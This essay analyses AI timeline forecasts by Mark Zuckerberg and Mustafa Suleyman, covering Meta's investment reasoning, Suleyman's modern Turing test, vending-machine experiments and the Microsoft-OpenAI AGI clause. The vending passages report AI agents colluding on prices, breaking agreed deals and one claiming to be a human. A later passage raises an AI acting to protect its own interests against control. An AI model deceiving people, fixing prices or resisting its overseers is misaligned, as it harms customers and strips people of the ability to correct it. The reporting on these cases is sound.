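In January 2025 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", as Fortune (2025) reported. On an earnings call later that month, he described an AI with the abilities of "around a good mid-level engineer" and said it could be one of the most important innovations in history. That spring he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI research within 12 to 18 months, or by about October 2026.

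Meta seems to have missed the 2025 deadline. In October 2025 Zuckerberg was still crediting improvements in Meta's assistant mainly to further training of Llama 4, and Meta Superintelligence Labs did not release its first model, Muse Spark, until 2026. Other companies did better, with models that could write a good deal of working code by the end of 2025. The prediction was therefore about right if the emphasis is on writing code, but a mid-level engineer also has to work out what vague requests mean, agree changes with other teams and fix what breaks months later.

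The prediction that AI would write most of the code has held up better. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that Meta's engineers were creating new apps "in a fraction of the time it would have taken before", which suggests heavy use of AI but doesn't show what share of the code it wrote. AI probably writes most of Meta's code too, since Meta could use much the same methods, but only a published figure would settle it.

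Zuckerberg's fastest assumptions about AI progress were fairly accurate for the industry but less accurate for Meta. That is a reasonable forecasting record, but it is weaker evidence that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, because it concerns writing code, which is one of the things AI does best.

### Why Meta builds early

In September 2025, Zuckerberg explained why Meta was spending so much on a technology with no known arrival date. Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of moving too slowly was higher. If a company planned for superintelligence in five years and it was possible in three, he argued, the company would be out of position for what he thought would be the most important technology in history. Meta had recently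 committed at least $600 billion through 2028 to data centers and its other business in the United States, including hiring.

Zuckerberg gave a wider range of years in October, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in "5, 7 years, or longer", which implies 2030, 2032 or later. He didn't say which group he belonged to, but he argued that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases.

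A simple example shows how the argument works. Suppose superintelligence arrives either early, in three years, or late, and Meta has to decide now which to build for. If Meta builds early and superintelligence comes late, it wastes $200 billion. If Meta waits and superintelligence comes early, it loses some amount L to rivals who were ready. If p is the chance of an early arrival, building early is the better bet when

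p × L > (1 − p) × $200 billion.

If the chance of early arrival is 50%, L has to be more than $200 billion. At 10%, L has to be more than $1.8 trillion, or about eight years of Meta's revenue at its early 2026 rate. At 1%, L has to be nearly $20 trillion.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it doesn't require an early arrival to be likely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Meta's spending is therefore poor evidence that superintelligence is near, or even that Zuckerberg thinks it is. But anyone can use the same argument to justify almost any budget by making L large enough.

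It also assumes that computing power would be Meta's bottleneck. In 2024 Meta had more H100s on the way than almost anyone, but it still fell behind in 2025. If its models aren't good enough when superintelligence becomes possible, Meta loses L whether or not it built early. Its rivals can also make the same calculation. If Meta and its rivals all build early, none of them gains much of a lead, and they all bear the cost.

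If Meta builds too early, it may well waste less than $200 billion. Zuckerberg said that spare capacity would go to Meta's recommendation and advertising systems, which were short of it, and that Meta could also sell some to other companies. In the "very worst case", he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too soon and taken "some loss and depreciation". AI chips lose much more of their value over two years than buildings do, but Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, had told investors in July that the company would order servers, the largest part of the cost, only as it needed them.

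Zuckerberg thought a bubble was "quite possible". In Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he describes how the companies that built railways and internet fibre took on too much debt and failed when demand came slowly, even though what they built proved valuable. Meta is better placed to withstand a bubble than those companies were, or than SoftBank is, because its advertising business brings in a great deal of cash. Advertising accounted for $50.1 billion of Meta's $51.2 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

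Meta benefits when people believe that superintelligence is close, though less directly than Nvidia, because it doesn't sell chips. The belief helps Meta recruit researchers who want to work on superintelligence, and makes shareholders more willing to accept its capital spending. That spending was $39.2 billion in 2024, and Meta forecasts $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors were mainly interested in better products that sell more ads, and saw superintelligence as a means to that end.

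### "The next few years"

On the earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people". South (2026) reports in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It* that Muse Spark took about ten months to build and raised use of Meta's assistant by double-digit percentages. Those are good results for a product, but they are little evidence of how close AI is to surpassing people in every way.

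*The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay Zuckerberg published on 10 August, predicts that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years" to make discoveries, start businesses and improve their health. This is the closest he has come to a plain forecast, with no "bet and act as if", but the date it implies has moved. In July 2025, he had already told investors that superintelligence would shape all of Meta's systems on a timescale of "a few years". If a few means three, the implied date was 2028 then and is 2029 now. Over the same period, Son's dates kept getting closer, while Zuckerberg's stayed about as far away as before.

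Critics derided the essay as fantastical, according to Fortune (2026). Some of it is about everyday life. Zuckerberg's own AI agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients, which wouldn't require superintelligence. He is more ambitious about science, where he expects AI to spend weeks or months testing and refining hypotheses.

Zuckerberg was surprised that so many AI developers were "so filled with doom", and wrote that he couldn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. His own argument for investing partly explains why, since a company that thinks superintelligence is coming whatever it does may dread the result but still decide that being late would be worse.

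Some of the worry has since come from inside Meta. "Superintelligence is arriving," Wang wrote in November 2026, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof, made with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Wang said AI could soon do AI research on its own, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). He found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Earlier in the year, Zuckerberg had told investors that no company would have leading models in future unless its models could improve themselves. The two positions are compatible if Meta constrains the process, but a great deal then depends on the constraints, and a company so worried about being late has a strong reason to keep them light.

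### LeCun's cat

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory and was the company's chief AI scientist until he left, disagreed with the optimists from the start. In the same week as Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2024, he told an audience in Davos that AI was "nowhere near human level intelligence". He said robots could not plan a complicated leap onto a piece of furniture, as a cat can, or learn in one go to clear the table and load the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. Engineers could already build the bodies, he said, but the robots needed to be smarter, and "we're missing something really, really big". He said he would be happy to see a machine as smart as a cat by the end of his career.

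LeCun has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, and people don't write down much of what a child knows about everyday objects such as plates. On this view, larger models will get better at what text can teach but will still lack this knowledge.

Zuckerberg comes closest to answering LeCun in his remark about the fastest assumptions. He argues from the pace of progress, while LeCun argues that an ability is missing, so both could be right. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes "nowhere near" look badly wrong for mathematics, and LeCun was plainly too pessimistic about how far these methods would go. But proving a theorem requires no physical skill, so the proof doesn't address his examples of physical tasks. Those examples matter more for Zuckerberg's forecast than for most others, because he defines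 superintelligence as surpassing people "in every way", whereas a definition limited to nearly all intellectual tasks could leave out loading a dishwasher.

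## Mustafa Suleyman's alternatives to an AGI date

Mustafa Suleyman began by arguing that people were paying too much attention to AGI. His 2023 book *The Coming Wave* proposed a lower threshold that he expected AI to reach much sooner. Most of his dated forecasts since then have been about particular kinds of work. He left Google in 2022 to found the AI company Inflection and moved to Microsoft in March 2024.

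### A million dollars in a few months

In a July 2023 essay for MIT Technology Review, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman complained that people talked either about the AI they already had or about AGI, which would come at "some hazy point in the future". He expected artificial capable intelligence (ACI) to come between the two. ACI could carry out complex real-world goals with little oversight, and could do most of a company's work without matching people at everything. Its effects on jobs and security would therefore come before AGI, and anyone watching only for AGI would miss them.

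He also wanted a new version of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a person or a machine. Suleyman thought language models had almost passed the original, and that passing revealed little about what they could do. In his "modern Turing test", an AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. It would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers.

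Suleyman wrote that this "could be as little as two years away", which implies 2025. He thought AI mainly lacked a reliable memory and the ability to break a large goal into smaller ones and complete them all. "As little as" gives only an earliest date, so he wasn't wrong when 2025 passed without a known success. But in December 2025, two and a half years after that prediction, he still expected AI to need up to two more years to pass the test, or until about 2027, according to a summary of the podcast Moonshots (2025).

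The test is much more specific than Huang's billion-dollar company, since it has a budget and a rough deadline, but it leaves open whether the $1 million is sales or profit. At a 10% profit margin, making $1 million in profit would take $10 million in sales. Either way, very few human shopkeepers could do it in a few months, so an AI could match a competent one and still fail. If thousands of people gave the same AI this task, their shops would also undercut one another, so an AI that passed when few people had it might later fail.

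Suleyman thought there should be a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone released an AI like this, because a system that can run a business can also hack a rival's. He calls the necessary precaution containment. In a later essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he explains "contain" as "secure and control", and separates it from alignment. Alignment means making an AI care enough about people not to harm them, and containment protects people if alignment fails.

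### AI shopkeepers

The closest published experiments use far smaller businesses. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and to avoid a negative balance. The model could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers.

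The AI lost money, and Anthropic reported that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, according to Anthropic. It did better in a second phase, with a newer model and shops in three cities. Futurism reported that in a similar trial at a newspaper's offices, the AI started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke.

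Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, which makes models easier to compare. An AI agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, paying a $2 daily fee. It has to order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. A leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first with $7,204, about 11% of that estimate.

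$7,204 is 14 times the starting money, which is better than the tenfold return Suleyman asks for. But the strong human strategy would return 126 times, so a high multiple is easy when the stake is only $500. Turning $100,000 into $1 million is much harder, because the AI has to find far more customers in the real world. The agents that ran real shops did worse than those that ran simulated ones, although the agents in the real shops were also older models.

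In August 2026, Andon Labs reported a version in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models had started coordinating prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Price-fixing is illegal for human shopkeepers in most countries. Suleyman's test measures only money, so an AI could pass it by breaking the law, which is a good argument for his pause.

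### Two to five generations of chips

Suleyman did eventually give a range of dates for AGI. In December 2024, Nilay Patel of The Verge asked him whether AGI was possible on current hardware, as OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently said. According to the transcript, Patel's *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*, Suleyman replied that Nvidia's GB200 chips couldn't do it, but that AGI would be plausible "at some point in the next two to five generations". He put each generation at 18 to 24 months, so the range is three to ten years, or late 2027 to late 2034. He also mentioned five to seven years, which implies 2029 to 2031, and said the uncertainty was so high that any categorical declaration felt "ungrounded".

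One advantage of linking the date to hardware is that the forecast moves automatically if new chips are late. But Suleyman didn't explain why AGI should need at least two more generations of hardware. A developer that wants more computing power can buy more of the current chips, as Meta has done, instead of waiting for better ones.

In the same interview he said that "AGI isn't the singularity". He defined the singularity as a system that keeps improving itself, ever faster, until it far exceeds human intelligence, and AGI as a general-purpose learning system that performs well wherever people do. He included physical labour in AGI, and said much of his scepticism came from the slow progress of robotics. But he thought AI could probably do most knowledge work within five to ten years (2029 to 2034).

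Separating AGI from runaway improvement is useful because people often assume the first would lead straight to the second. An AI could be as good as an average office worker and still be no help in designing a better AI. The distinction is less comforting if AI learns to do research before everything else, which seems quite possible given how good it has become at code and mathematics.

### The AGI clause

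Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depended on the definition of AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover any AGI system. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and could have lost access to OpenAI's most valuable product. The 2023 agreement's threshold of $100 billion in profits gave Microsoft some protection, since OpenAI was nowhere near it.

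*Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the contract also barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a business as large as Microsoft.

Nvidia and SoftBank gain when people believe AGI is close. Microsoft, however, stood to lose in 2024 if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. Suleyman's long and uncertain range therefore suited his employer, as did his remark to Patel that the definition of AGI was "very unclear". He may well have believed both, since the definition was unclear and he had been dismissive of the AGI debate before he joined Microsoft.

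The two companies revised the contract on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but a computing limit applied if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI first. But OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, so a great deal of money would still have depended on the panel's decision.

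That arrangement lasted six months. In an amendment of April 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it would keep paying Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes that the clause no longer applies, and the wording supports him. When Huang announced in September that an OpenAI model had brought AGI, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer seem to have depended on whether he was right.

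### Humanist superintelligence

Nine days after the October revision, Suleyman announced a new team at Microsoft to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that people keep limited, controllable and in their service. In his launch essay he rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". He argued that every company and government at once would need to contain and align a superintelligence able to keep improving itself, "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". He had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how they could do that. He therefore proposed building systems for particular problems, with real limits on their autonomy.

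His best example is medicine. He wrote that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. He expected "medical superintelligence" within a few years. A system that only diagnoses disease is probably easier to control than one that can do anything, which is an advantage of his approach. Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence would not be limited to one subject.

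Suleyman's definitions are not very consistent, though. In a June 2026 interview, Decoder's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, he defined a superintelligence as "a general-purpose learner" that can understand a completely new domain almost immediately. A system limited to medicine would not qualify. He also said superintelligence was "just around the corner", but that human-level performance at most tasks was "still very far from superintelligence" and getting there would probably take a couple more big breakthroughs. He put the singularity decades away. It is hard to derive a date for superintelligence from these statements.

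He also admits that one company's restraint may achieve little if less careful developers can move faster. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", but he told Goldman and Kahn that developers should go "as fast as possible" within the limits of safety. How fast that is depends on where the limits are, and he hasn't given a test for when a system would exceed them.

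Suleyman's dispute with Anthropic also centres on control. Anthropic trains Claude to treat its own consciousness as an open question, while Suleyman is certain that AI isn't conscious. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that an AI which believes its rights are under attack could become impossible to control. An AI that acts to protect its interests is dangerous whether or not it feels anything, so this worry doesn't depend on who is right about consciousness. But Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to refuse orders as a "conscientious objector", and an AI that never refuses is only as safe as the person giving it orders. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and is also a customer, but it wants to stop paying for Anthropic's models.

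### Twelve to eighteen months

Suleyman made his most widely reported forecast to the Financial Times in February 2026. He said most tasks in white-collar computer work, such as those of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which implies February to August 2027. Many people took this as a forecast about jobs. UTS (2026), a commentary from an Australian university, said he had "sounded the death knell for white-collar workers".

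Patel read the sentence back to Suleyman in the Decoder interview in June and asked if that was still his timeline. "I said tasks," Suleyman replied. "So that does not mean jobs." He explained that a job is made up of many tasks, and that automating the routine ones leaves people more time for judgement and creative work. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, treated this as a reversal.

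Suleyman is right that he said "tasks" in February, and economists do distinguish tasks from jobs. But the distinction is less reassuring about jobs than he suggests. Suppose AI fully automates tasks that take up 60% of an accountant's time. Forty accountants could then do the work of 100, and the other 60 would keep their jobs only if clients wanted two and a half times as much accounting. This can happen, as it did with Huang's radiologists, but nobody can assume it will. Patel asked twice whether the timeline still held, and Suleyman never clearly said yes.

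In a new version of his forecast on 7 December 2026, Suleyman said that models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks". He thought this likely in 2027 and certain by 2028 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*).

| Date of statement | What would arrive | Time stated | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI that passes the modern Turing test | As little as 2 years | 2025 at the earliest |
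| December 2024 | AGI | 2 to 5 chip generations | 2027 to 2034 |
| December 2024 | AI able to do most knowledge work | 5 to 10 years | 2029 to 2034 |
| December 2025 | AI that passes the modern Turing test | Within 2 years | 2027 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of most computer-based tasks | 12 to 18 months | February to August 2027 |
| December 2026 | AI better than people at many, if not most, digital tasks | Likely in 2027, certainly by 2028 | 2027 or 2028 |

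The June statement was mostly a clarification, but the December one was a retreat. "Most" became "many, if not most", and the final deadline is up to 16 months later. Less obviously, "fully automated" became "exceed human-level performance". Full automation requires offices to hand the work over, which means trusting the software, connecting it to their records and deciding who is responsible for mistakes. A model can be better than people at a task for years before that happens. Even so, the December forecast is much bolder than his 2024 forecast that AI would be able to do most knowledge work between 2029 and 2034.

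The February forecast will probably fail. AI agents still fall short of professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and fully automating most office tasks by August 2027 would require a large improvement and very quick adoption. The December forecast has a good chance of coming true, especially because "many" is easy to satisfy.

Suleyman bases these forecasts on computing power. In June he told Decoder that developers had increased the computation behind their models a trillionfold in 15 years, and that performance had risen "log-linearly", meaning that each tenfold increase in computation adds roughly the same amount to a model's score. He expected three more tenfold increases in the next three years. A trillionfold increase is 12 tenfold increases, or one every 15 months, so at the old rate the next three would take nearly four years.

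This is a reasonable basis for expecting better scores, but it doesn't establish what score is enough to automate an accountant's work. Patel, who trained as a lawyer, also objected that coding is easy to train for because a computer can check at once whether code runs, while no such check exists for a legal argument. Suleyman answered that good code also requires taste and judgement, and that chatbots had reached human level in conversation without any automatic check. When Patel asked how he measured that, Suleyman said that his AI assistant's daily briefing was better than his chief of staff's, which is weak evidence for a claim about human-level conversation in general.

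### Two or three months behind

Microsoft sells AI to the offices Suleyman's forecasts describe. He told Decoder that 493 of the 500 largest companies store and process most of their data on Microsoft's systems. A manager who expects AI to automate most office tasks within 18 months has a good reason to buy it now. The June clarification also suited Microsoft, which charges for much of its office software by the user. A forecast that its customers will soon have far fewer employees would not help it sell that software.

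Microsoft has less need than OpenAI or Anthropic to have the best model, because it can sell theirs as well as its own. In December, Suleyman said his own models were "deliberately" two or perhaps three months behind the best ones, because keeping up with the leaders costs so much. That is plausible as a business strategy, but "deliberately" overstates it a little. In June he had said he wanted to "set the frontier ourselves over the next few years", and that it would take time to get there. Microsoft had been free to try only since the previous October.

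Staying behind would help with control if Microsoft used the time to learn from other companies' mistakes, but two or three months isn't long to do that. If a rival built a model in January that nobody could safely contain, Microsoft would be on course to have a similar one by April.
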